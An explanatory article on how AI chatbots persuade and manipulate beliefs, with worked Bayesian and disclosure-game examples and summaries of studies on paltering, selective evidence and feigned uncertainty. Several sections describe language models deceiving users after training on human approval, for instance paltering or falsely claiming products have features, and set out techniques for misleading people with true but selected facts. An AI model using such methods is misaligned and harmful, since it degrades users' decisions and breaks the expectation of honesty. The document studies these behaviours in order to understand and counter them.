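# Persuasion and Manipulation of Beliefs by AI Systems Through Argument

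## What is persuasion by argument, and when is it manipulation?

AI persuasion is a change in someone's beliefs or attitudes that an AI system causes by communicating with them. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues and can converse on almost any subject. People consult them about money, health and politics. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argued that chatbots create a new kind of risk because they can adjust their approach after every reply, shift a person's views in small steps over a long conversation, and produce more text than anyone could review. They also noted that people often want to be persuaded, for instance when they are trying to lose weight or learn a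 skill. Telling fair influence from unfair is difficult, and philosophers have not settled how to do it even between humans.

In an invented example, a town council plans to close Mill Street, its main shopping street, to cars, and puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about the plan. A resident who doubts that the closure will help the shops starts a conversation with it. The chatbot is the persuader, the party that argues, and the resident is the target, the party whose belief may change.

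### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Say the resident's credence that the closure will raise the shops' takings is 0.25. In odds, that is 1 to 3. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a consistent reasoner should hold after learning something new:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the chatbot reports that takings rose in a neighbouring town after a similar closure. The resident thinks such a rise has a probability of 0.6 if the Mill Street closure would work and 0.2 if it would not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 3 by 3 gives even odds,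 so her credence rises to 0.5.

That calculation is right only if she correctly understands how the evidence reached her. If the chatbot had searched twenty towns for a success to report, she would almost certainly have heard of one whether or not closures work. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and her credence should have stayed near 0.25, even though everything she read was true.

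### How studies measure persuasion

How a language model argues depends a good deal on post-training, the further training developers use to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. In one common form, people rate the model's answers and the training pushes it towards answers they approve of. Developers can reward persuasiveness in the same way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that post-training raised models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%. This is a relative increase, so it would turn an 8-point shift in opinion into one of about 12 points.

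The points come from rating scales. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a typical design. Participants first rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with a model for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over information cards, and everyone gave a second rating. The effect is the change in average rating among those who talked to the model minus the change in the control group, in percentage points. If average support for the Mill Street plan rises from 40 to 52 among those who talked to the model and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the effect is 9 points. Other studies divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around the average, so that readers can compare results from different scales. With a standard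 deviation of 30, an effect of 9 points is 0.3 standard deviations.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) illustrates the size of a ten-point shift with a man who walks into a bar mildly against beer, chats with the barman, and leaves lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine.

Such numbers need careful interpretation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that favoured one side, so their effect is what a conversation adds to reading slanted material. A study whose control group reads nothing measures a larger effect. A rating of support also differs from a credence, because it may rise when the resident learns a fact or when she warms to the plan for no reason she could name. The rating does not show how the model persuaded her, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and separately count how often the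 model used manipulative cues, which they call its propensity. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

### Lies, bluffs and palters

Writers disagree about how broadly to define "persuasion". Simon reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues use it for any influence on belief or action that a person can in theory resist, which includes manipulation but excludes coercion. The broader definition fits the experiments better because a scale from 0 to 100 measures the effects of both fair and unfair influence.

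Lying is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most widely accepted definition, on which a liar makes a statement she believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Whether a chatbot believes anything is contested, so applying the definition requires a stand-in for belief. The least contentious is the material in the model's input. If that material includes a council report showing that takings fell in the neighbouring town, and the chatbot writes that they rose, the reply is equivalent to a lie.

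A deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception. Deception doesn't require a statement. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. Under one amended definition, persuaders who have no opinion on the matter can also deceive. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. The amendment fits a language model that makes a confident claim with nothing to support it, although the definition still requires an intention to convince.

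Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) opens with Bill Clinton's answer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship", which was accurate in the present tense but left many viewers believing that there had never been one. On Mill Street, the resident asks whether trade fell in the neighbouring town. It did, but the chatbot answers only that four new cafés have opened there since the closure, which is also true. If she had instead remarked that the shops there must be thriving, and the chatbot had not corrected her, it would have misled her by omission. Rogers and colleagues call that "lying by omission", but the traditional definition of a lie requires a statement, so under that definition it is deception but not lying. A minority of philosophers count every statement made with intent to deceive as a lie,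 including palters.

A bluff misleads someone about intentions. The chatbot would be bluffing on the council's behalf if it wrote that the council will withdraw its offer of free parking unless residents back the plan this month, when the council intends to keep the offer regardless. A bluff stated outright like this is usually also a lie. In a double bluff, the speaker tells a suspicious listener the truth and relies on not being believed.

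Much misleading argument contains no plain lies or bluffs like these. Selective evidence is true evidence chosen because it favours one conclusion, with the rest left out, such as the one success from twenty towns. Feigned uncertainty is claiming to know less, or to doubt more, than one does, as when the chatbot calls the effect on trade "still unclear" even though the council's finished report is in its input. Strategic vagueness is choosing imprecise words so that hearers infer more than the speaker states or could defend, as in "traders elsewhere have seen strong results".

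### Rival accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, intentional influence on someone's beliefs that bypasses or misuses their reasoning, typically while hiding how it works. This definition covers more than deception. A chatbot that tells the resident that good parents support the closure is playing on guilt, but it may not give the resident any false belief. Critics dispute nearly every phrase in the definition.

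The definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow if read strictly and too broad if read loosely. The strict reading fits subliminal advertising, at least as popular legend has it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips, exaggeration and gaslighting leave a good deal of deliberation in place, so this reading excludes most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

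Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend the covert-influence account, which holds that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Work on language models still relies on this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often operates covertly and escapes scrutiny. The standard objection is that people call nagging and peer pressure manipulative even though both are visible. Some defenders reply that the intention is what must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a phone does not hide the intention either.

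Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, an attempt to get someone into a faulty mental state such as a false belief, a misplaced emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Still others treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion, and a few doubt that any definition will cover all the cases.

For AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, broke the concept into four criteria instead of choosing among these accounts:

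- *Incentive*: influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness or moral status.
- *Covertness*: the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change them.
- *Harm*: the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

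Each criterion has problems. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Covertness comes in degrees, and people don't know most things about the software they use. Judging harm requires a baseline, some view of what the resident would have come to think without the chatbot, and in politics that baseline is disputed.

El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which provides "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Manipulation is therefore harmful as a process, regardless of its outcome, but either kind can have a harmful outcome. Sound nutritional advice, for instance, can harm a child with an unknown allergy. They concede that the line "is hard to sustain in practice".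 For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

### A true but one-sided argument

Suppose the council's staff believe the closure is good for the town. They instruct the chatbot to argue for it and to leave out one accurate figure, that ambulances took forty seconds longer during the trial week. The staff think roadworks caused the delay and expect residents to wrongly blame the closure.

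This is not manipulation on a strict bypassing account, since the argument works only if the resident reasons competently from what she reads. Nor is it manipulation on trickery accounts that go by the persuader's own view, because the staff think their reasons are good and their conclusion is true. On the covert-influence account, the answer depends on what has to be hidden, because the resident can see that the chatbot is making a case but cannot see the gap in it. Carroll and colleagues accept that people can manipulate with true statements, and give the example of someone who keeps a friend off a plane by describing real, recent crashes. By their criteria, the chatbot's argument is intended, since the staff planned it, and covert, but it may harm nobody. El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions support both answers, because the chatbot supplies relevant facts but cherry-picking is on their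 list of persuasive mechanisms.

The most exact treatment of such cases comes from Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, who calls them "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to persuade the target of a thesis.
2. The persuader holds the thesis to be true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of some accurate information that the target might take as important evidence against it.
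4. The persuader deliberately leaves that information out, for fear that it will mislead the target.
5. The target has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

The fifth condition usually determines whether an argument is manipulative. People expect salespeople and politicians to present one side, and courts tell jurors that the rules keep some evidence from them. A chatbot labelled as speaking for the closure campaign could therefore leave out the ambulance figure without manipulating anyone in Breakey's sense, while the same text from a council information service would be manipulative. Breakey objects that the method fails a "sunlight test" because it works only while the target does not know about it. The Bayesian calculation supports this objection, since a resident who knows that the chatbot picks its evidence can put a better likelihood ratio on what it tells her.

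The staff could argue that they were short of space. Breakey accepts this defence, since nobody can mention everything and it is legitimate to put the strongest points first. The defence is weaker in long discussions, though, and hardly applies to a chatbot that can answer questions for hours. The staff could also argue that any summary has to select, so selecting on purpose cannot be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation answers a similar defence of "nudges", small design choices that steer people's decisions, with the example of a man on a packed underground train. He is bound to jostle other passengers, but that does not entitle him to shove a rival for the same job out of the door.

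Breakey's second condition, that the persuader believes the thesis, fits language models badly. An operator can assign a model either side of a question, and it is doubtful that the model then believes the side it argues. Breakey says explicitly that arguments outside the definition may still wrong the target for the same reasons. The council's staff could claim one mitigating feature, that they believed their thesis, which a persuader indifferent to the truth of its thesis lacks.

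### A system with no clear intention

The resident could get the same one-sided case for the closure without anyone planning it, even if the council asked its chatbot only for helpful answers. This could happen if raters gave higher marks during post-training to replies that sounded sure and skipped complications. Carroll and colleagues thought such a result likely in general. They argued that, without constraints, a model trained on human approval has an incentive to win that approval by any available means, and that a model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating its training text.

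This case is not manipulation on accounts that require an aim. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery view, on which manipulation is an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. A system with no views about norms can't make such an attempt. But the resident has the same facts, the same gap and the same unwarranted credence whether or not the system had an aim, which is the argument for dropping the intent requirement. In favor of keeping it, Carroll and colleagues observe that a system trying random actions during training might mislead someone once by accident, and calling that manipulation stretches the word.

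Researchers have considered ways to test for intent without settling what goes on in a machine's mind. One proposal is to check whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A tester could play the resident, dismiss the new cafés as irrelevant, and see whether the system argues for the same conclusion in another way. If it reliably does, the influence looks planned. Researchers have not agreed on such a test, or on how much planning would be enough to show intent.

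Michael Klenk has proposed a middle position, in which manipulation is careless influence: the manipulator disregards whether its method reveals reasons to people. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* extends this idea to online systems, where an influence can be non-accidental because of its function even though nobody intended it. This account fits the approval-trained chatbot rather well. Its one-sidedness is no accident, since training kept that style because it earned approval, regardless of whether it gave people good reasons.

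Google DeepMind's definitions of manipulation have changed in how they treat intent. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues defined manipulative outputs by what they are likely to do to a person's decision-making, without mentioning intent. Two years later, Akbulut and colleagues, an overlapping group, wrote of "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. In their experiment, they gave the model a hidden goal in the prompt. In one version they also told it to use particular manipulative cues, and in another they specified no cues and told it not to deceive. Neither version covers a chatbot with no assigned goal, which is more common outside the laboratory.

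Intent is the weakest of the four criteria for testing a system before release, because incentives, covertness and the content of the replies are easier to inspect. Formal theories of dialogue and legal definitions distinguish persuasion from manipulation in other ways, and the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Intent matters more for assigning blame, where Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for making a system safe, however unpredictably it behaves.

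## How can true but selected evidence mislead a careful reasoner?

A reasoner who applies Bayes' rule correctly can still be misled by selected evidence, as the Mill Street resident would be by one success picked from twenty towns. A medical example with more data shows how large the error can get and what would correct it.

### Eight successes from twenty trials

Suppose a company has run twenty trials of a treatment. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.4 if it does not. Eight succeeded and twelve failed. A patient who thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the treatment works asks the company's chatbot about the evidence.

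Each success multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, which is 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, which is 2/3. For the whole record, the likelihood ratio is

1.5⁸ × (2/3)¹² = 1.5⁻⁴ ≈ 0.198

Her odds fall from 1 to about 0.198, which is a credence of about 0.165. But if the chatbot describes only the eight successes and she thinks they are the whole record, the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, and her credence rises to about 0.96.

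Now suppose she knows that the company ran twenty trials and that the chatbot leaves out failures. She can work out that twelve trials failed, and she arrives at 0.165 again, exactly as if she had read the full record. The chatbot's words are the same in both cases. What changes the answer is her belief about where the eight successes came from:

| What the patient believes | Likelihood ratio | Her credence |
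|---|---|---|
| Eight trials, all reported | 25.6 | 0.96 |
| Twelve trials, failures left out | 5.1 | 0.84 |
| Sixteen trials, failures left out | 1 | 0.50 |
| Twenty trials, failures left out | 0.198 | 0.165 |

The rule for choosing which trials to quote matters as well as the number of trials. If the chatbot always quotes exactly three successes, a patient who takes them for the whole record will put the probability that the treatment works at 0.77. But the company would have at least three successes to quote from twenty trials more than 99% of the time, whether or not the treatment works, so a patient who knows the rule should stay at about 0.5.

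A careful patient might suspect that trials are missing without being told, because even if the treatment works, eight trials would all succeed only 1.7% of the time. Suppose she initially thinks it equally likely that the company ran eight trials and reported them all, or ran twenty and reported only the successes. After reading about the eight successes, she should put the probability of selective reporting at about 0.92, and the probability she gives to the treatment working should fall to about 0.22.

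That defence depends on her knowing what success rates are realistic, and a persuader can get around it by including a few failures. Eight successes and three failures look ordinary, since eleven unselected trials of a working treatment would produce that result about 18% of the time. A patient who thinks she has seen every result would put the probability that the treatment works at 0.88.

The patient's arithmetic is correct in all of these cases. When she goes wrong, she has misjudged how the persuader chose the evidence.

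### Do people correct for selection?

Many people fail to correct for selected evidence even when they know how it was selected. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers drawn at random by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants each saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. The instructions explained all this, and participants had to pass a test on it before starting.

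In one experiment, participants estimated the average of six numbers. A participant who saw 130 and guessed that the average was above 100 might then be shown only the other numbers above 100, such as 110, 130 and 150. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, so their expected average is 70 and the best estimate for all six is 110. Someone who ignores the hidden numbers would instead answer 130, the average of the four visible ones. Among participants who followed a stable method, 87% either corrected exactly for the hidden numbers or ignored them entirely, and a substantial share ignored them. A control group saw the same visible numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one, and the two groups' estimates differed sharply. Both groups had the same information, so hiding the numbers caused the error.

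Enke then tested whether people found the correction too hard or never thought of it. More people ignored the missing numbers when the arithmetic was more laborious, even though those numbers were just as easy to infer. An on-screen reminder of the numbers they could not see cut the neglect by about half. Both results suggest that many participants did not think of the missing evidence. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes.

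Reminding people that evidence may be selective has a similar effect in conversations with AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that a language model can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in participants' political attitudes by about 48%. This fits the idea that people's beliefs about a source matter, but the warning also mentioned honest mistakes and manipulation, so the study doesn't test that idea in isolation. Participants also had no figure from which to calculate how far to discount what they read. Selected true material can shift the judgements of AI agents too, according to *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), and it can spread through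 networks of people without a central persuader.

### Choosing which evidence to produce

The company chose which of its existing results to show, but a persuader can also choose what evidence to collect in the first place. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this can change what a fully rational target does even when she knows the persuader's goal.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, such as by choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge would always acquit without an investigation, and would convict 30% of defendants if the investigation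 always established guilt or innocence with certainty.

The prosecutor can do twice as well as that. His best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it returns "guilty" for 30 of each. When the judge hears "guilty", her credence is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

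That is just enough to convict, because the model assumes that a judge who is indifferent between the two verdicts does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60 of the 100, knowing that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor can't get more convictions than this, because if the investigation returned "guilty" for 31 innocent people, the judge's credence on hearing that result would drop to 30/61, or about 0.49, and she would acquit everyone.

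This works because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's credences after the investigation average out to the 0.3 she began with, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor loses nothing by making her certain that 40 defendants are innocent, because she would have acquitted them anyway, and this lets him raise her credence in the guilt of the other 60 to the 0.5 she needs to convict. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain whenever the target would not already do what he wants and a small change in her belief would not alter her action. If the judge's sentence instead rose in proportion to her credence, and the prosecutor cared only about the average sentence, no investigation would help him.

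The judge is not deceived, because she holds a credence of 0.5 about a group of defendants of whom exactly half are guilty. But the investigation does not make her verdicts more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, 70 of 100 verdicts would have been correct. With the investigation, 70 are still correct (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), but her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people rather than acquittals of guilty ones.

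The result depends on strong assumptions about the persuader. He has to commit to an investigation before he knows how it will turn out, the judge has to see which one he chose, and he has to report the result honestly. If he could decide what to report afterwards, he would always report guilt, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit. If he could run several investigations in private and present the best, she would face the same problem as the patient with the missing trials. But a judge who knew that he could withhold results might take silence as a sign that they hurt his case. Kamenica (2019) states explicitly that the theory concerns targets who understand how the information is generated.

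Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to lobbyists who choose which studies to fund and to companies that offer free trials. Chatbots usually fit the model less well, because users rarely see the instructions that govern what a chatbot discloses, and an operator can change those instructions at any time. Such a user is easier to mislead than the judge. The model shows how much influence a persuader has even over someone who knows how the evidence was selected.

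### How palterers and their targets judge it

Paltering is misleading someone by selecting which true things to say in a single answer. Rogers and colleagues measured its effect in a staged negotiation in which 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer the researchers had trained. The land was worth far more for commercial building than for homes, and the buyers secretly planned to build commercially. When the sellers asked about their plans, some buyers admitted them, some lied that they would build homes, and others paltered by saying, truthfully, that they had only ever developed residential property before.

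Among sellers who heard the truth, 92% believed that the buyer planned to build commercially, compared with 8% after the palter and 3% after the lie. Sellers who heard the truth would accept $53.6 million on average, compared with $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant, though a study of 80 people could easily miss a small difference. Sellers also trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyer's plans.

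People find paltering much easier to justify than lying. In another experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, with a $1 bonus if it sold. When the dishonest option was a lie, 55% chose it. When it was a palter, a true but misleading statement about how well the car had started in freezing weather, 71% chose it, even though it gave them a 60% chance of a sale, compared with 80% for the lie.

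Targets judge paltering more harshly than palterers do. Rogers and colleagues asked 258 people to judge one palter about a car, half of them as the seller who made it and half as the buyer it misled. On a scale from 1 to 7 that combined honesty, trustworthiness and lack of deceptiveness, sellers gave themselves 3.42 and buyers gave them 2.49. The gap was wider in an online negotiation over land, where buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 and the sellers they dealt with rated the buyers' honesty at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues' explanation is that palterers focus on whether their words were true, while targets focus on the false impression they were left with.

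Palterers did have some misgivings, however. Their self-rating of 3.42 was below the middle of the scale, while buyers told to be honest rated themselves at 6.1. People also judged their own palters more harshly when answering a direct question than when volunteering information, which matters for chatbots because they mostly answer questions. Targets gave their low ratings only after the researchers had told them the truth, which may never happen outside a laboratory.

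The paper's evidence on how common paltering is deserves less weight. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21% for outright lies. The work of one co-author, Francesca Gino, has since come under review. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where co-authors record who handled the data, three of the other four co-authors say that Gino was involved in collecting data for this survey but not for any of the experiments. The fourth did not know.

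Post-training can encourage a language model to palter, or mislead with true statements, because people like the answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared small language models before and after training on human feedback and used another model to label their replies. Paltering became more common in all three sets of test conversations. In the shopping set, users' purchases suited them less well when a reply contained a palter, by 0.49 on the study's scale before training and by 0.89 after. After training, paltering did more harm than any other misleading technique in the comparison.

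Plain falsehoods increased as well. When a product lacked a feature the user wanted, in 12% of cases before training and 68% afterwards one model claimed the product had it, so the training did not replace its lies with palters. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the labels are uncertain because human raters often disagreed about which replies were misleading.

### Why checking each sentence is not enough

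A fact-checker who checks each of the company's eight successes will find them all accurate. Reading the text more closely will not help, because a chatbot can write exactly the same words whether the eight successes came from eight trials or from twenty. The checker needs to know about the other twelve trials, or at least how many there were.

For most subjects, nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts, so the checker has to decide what a fair answer would have included. This difficulty has shaped how researchers test AI systems. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, for deceptive output from language models. All of them test for made-up content, but only 18% test for omissions. Three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis, but none focuses on them. A model could therefore do well on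 most of these tests and still mislead people the way the company's chatbot does.

It is less clear how often AI persuaders mislead using only true statements. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, analysed 3,563 conversations in which a language model or a person argued for an assigned answer to a question on a topic such as physics or probability. Language models made false statements in 51% of their conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37%. Only 51 of all the conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements but no false ones, so a checker who looked only for falsehoods would have flagged almost every conversation that contained misleading statements.

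That reassuring figure may be largely due to the questions, each of which had one correct answer. If a sourdough starter doubles every day and fills its jar on day ten, it is hard to argue that the jar was half full on day five without saying something false. In the Mill Street example, and in most political arguments, a persuader can find plenty of true evidence for either side and has less need to invent any.

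Misleading statements were also the hardest category to identify. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations separately, and their agreement on this label was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Every other label scored at least 0.48. Persuaders who used misleading statements had about 1.5 times the odds of success. This link may not be causal, because Jones and colleagues did not assign the tactic at random, and the link disappeared when they looked only at each persuader's opening message.

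### One-sided but honest arguments

When evidence is missing, one-sidedness alone doesn't show bad faith. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is, but he misleads nobody because the judge knows his aim and method. Breakey's fifth condition similarly allows for advocates, whose targets expect to hear one side.

An argument may also be one-sided for innocent reasons. Sometimes the evidence does point one way. If a treatment succeeds 95% of the time, eight trials chosen without regard to their results will all succeed about two times in three. A persuader may also be passing on, in good faith, a selection that someone else made. If the company had published only its successes, an independent chatbot that summarised the published trials would give the patient the same eight results as the company's own chatbot, because it would have no access to the failures either.

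The patient can learn more by asking how many trials the company ran. A persuader that argues openly for the treatment can answer "twenty" and keep making its case, and she can then revise her estimate from 0.96 back to 0.165. If it knows the number but replies with another success story, it is paltering in response to a direct question, which even people who palter find harder to excuse.

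## How does pretending to be uncertain change what others believe?

When the patient asks how many trials the company ran, the company's chatbot could also say that it doesn't know. That answer is false if the number is in the chatbot's input, but she would find it hard to disprove because checking facts about the treatment wouldn't reveal what the chatbot had access to.

### Denial, exaggerated doubt and false inquiry

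The simplest way to pretend to be uncertain is to claim not to know. This hides evidence and also gives the speaker an excuse for not sharing it, so the listener has less reason to suspect that the missing evidence is unfavorable.

A persuader can instead exaggerate doubt about a settled matter, which weakens evidence the target already has. Suppose the Mill Street resident has a credence of 0.5 that trade fell in the neighbouring town. She then reads a report finding that it did, and no expert disputes the report. She assumes that a sound report is right 90% of the time and a worthless one is right half the time. If she gives the report a 0.9 probability of being sound, the likelihood ratio is 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1, and her credence rises to 0.86. If the council's chatbot then calls the methods "controversial" and she lowers that probability to 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.70/0.30 and her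 credence to 0.70.

The chatbot has offered no evidence about trade. Even if she came to think the report worthless, she would only return to 0.5. This method therefore mostly suits persuaders who gain when people stay undecided or put off acting. The tobacco industry used it against research on smoking, and researchers have since modelled its effect on whole communities.

A persuader can also pretend to be undecided. The chatbot might say that it has no view on the closure, ask the resident a series of questions that each raise a point in favour, and then say that it is starting to favour the plan. She has no reason to suspect that the points were chosen to support one side, and the apparent change of mind itself looks like evidence. If she thinks a fair inquirer would come to favour the closure with probability 0.7 if it would help the shops and 0.3 if it would not, her credence that it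 would help rises from 0.25 to 0.44. It should stay at 0.25, because the chatbot would have claimed to change its mind whether or not the closure would help.

Honest uncertainty is calibrated, which means that when a speaker gives statements a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them are true. A calibrated speaker can sound as doubtful as one who is pretending, but her doubts help listeners decide what to rely on. People may also overstate their doubt without trying to mislead. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people hedge out of politeness, especially towards those of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. Shi and colleagues call doubt "strategic underconfidence" when it serves a goal, such as avoiding commitment or accountability.

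### Unravelling

Of the ways to pretend to be uncertain, economists have analysed denying knowledge most exactly. They use disclosure games, in which a speaker chooses whether to reveal evidence that the listener can check. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom described a salesman who can withhold data about his product or describe it vaguely but cannot misreport it, and a buyer who can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other and the buyer draws sensible conclusions from every report, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. He credited Sanford Grossman, who published his own version in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

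Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the result with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will expect a silent student to have an average of 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 therefore gains by revealing their grades too. Once they do, the employer expects 2.45 from those still silent, and the next group reveals its grades. This process, called unravelling, continues because the best students in any silent group are better than the group's average. It ends when the only silent students are those at the very bottom, who have nothing to gain from revealing their grades.

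Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium the salesman reports his most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. A patient who reasoned like this would not be impressed by a chatbot that always quotes three successes.

The theorem assumes the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested dropping that assumption by making the amount of data random and impossible to verify, but did not explore the idea.

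### When the speaker might not know

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, some speakers have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, so speakers with bad news can withhold it and pass as having no evidence. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this model further.

Suppose the quality of a company's treatment is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the company has measured it with probability 0.5. If the company knows the quality, it can reveal it with proof or claim not to know. If it doesn't know, it can only say so. In both cases, it wants the patient to estimate the quality as high as possible.

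1. Let T be the patient's estimate when a company claims ignorance. A company that knows its quality is above T gains by revealing it, and one that knows its quality is below T gains by claiming ignorance. T is therefore also the cut-off between the two.
2. Of 1,000 such companies, 500 do not know their quality, and their average is 0.5. Of the 500 that do know, 500T fall below the cut-off, with an average of T/2.
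3. A patient who understands all this sets her estimate at the average quality of all the companies that claim ignorance:

   T = (500 × 0.5 + 500T × T/2) / (500 + 500T)

4. Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and the only positive solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

About 207 companies that know their quality therefore claim ignorance alongside the 500 that really are ignorant, so 29% of those who claim not to know are pretending. The patient can't tell which ones they are, so she rates every company in the group at 0.41. Her estimate is right for the group as a whole, but she overrates a pretender with a quality of 0.1 and underrates the honest companies, whose average is 0.5.

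For any probability q that the company knows, the same steps give

T = ((1 − q)/2 + qT²/2) / ((1 − q) + qT)

which simplifies to qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, with the solution

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

The share of ignorance claims that are false is 1 − √(1 − q).

| Probability that the company knows (q) | Cut-off (T) | Ignorance claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
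| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

As q approaches 1, √(1 − q) and the cut-off both approach 0, and unravelling returns. As q rises, a company that knows its quality becomes less likely to pretend it doesn't, but a claim of ignorance becomes much more likely to be false, because fewer companies really don't know their quality.

A patient who believes every company that says "we don't know" would keep her estimate of quality at 0.5, so companies would hide any quality below 0.5. If there is a 99% chance that a company knows its quality (q = 0.99), the true average quality among companies that say "we don't know" would be about 0.25. Her error is largest when the speaker almost certainly knows, so it matters a great deal whether people think a chatbot has the answer.

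In practice, listeners often can't tell what a speaker knew. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the example of Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general who told senators in 2007 that he could not recall much about the dismissal of several federal prosecutors. His motives were still unclear ten years later. The problem also arises when a speaker has several pieces of evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model by Shin in which the speaker has a set of favourable and unfavourable signals and can show any of them, like the company with twenty trials. Unravelling fails here too if the listener doesn't know how many signals there are.

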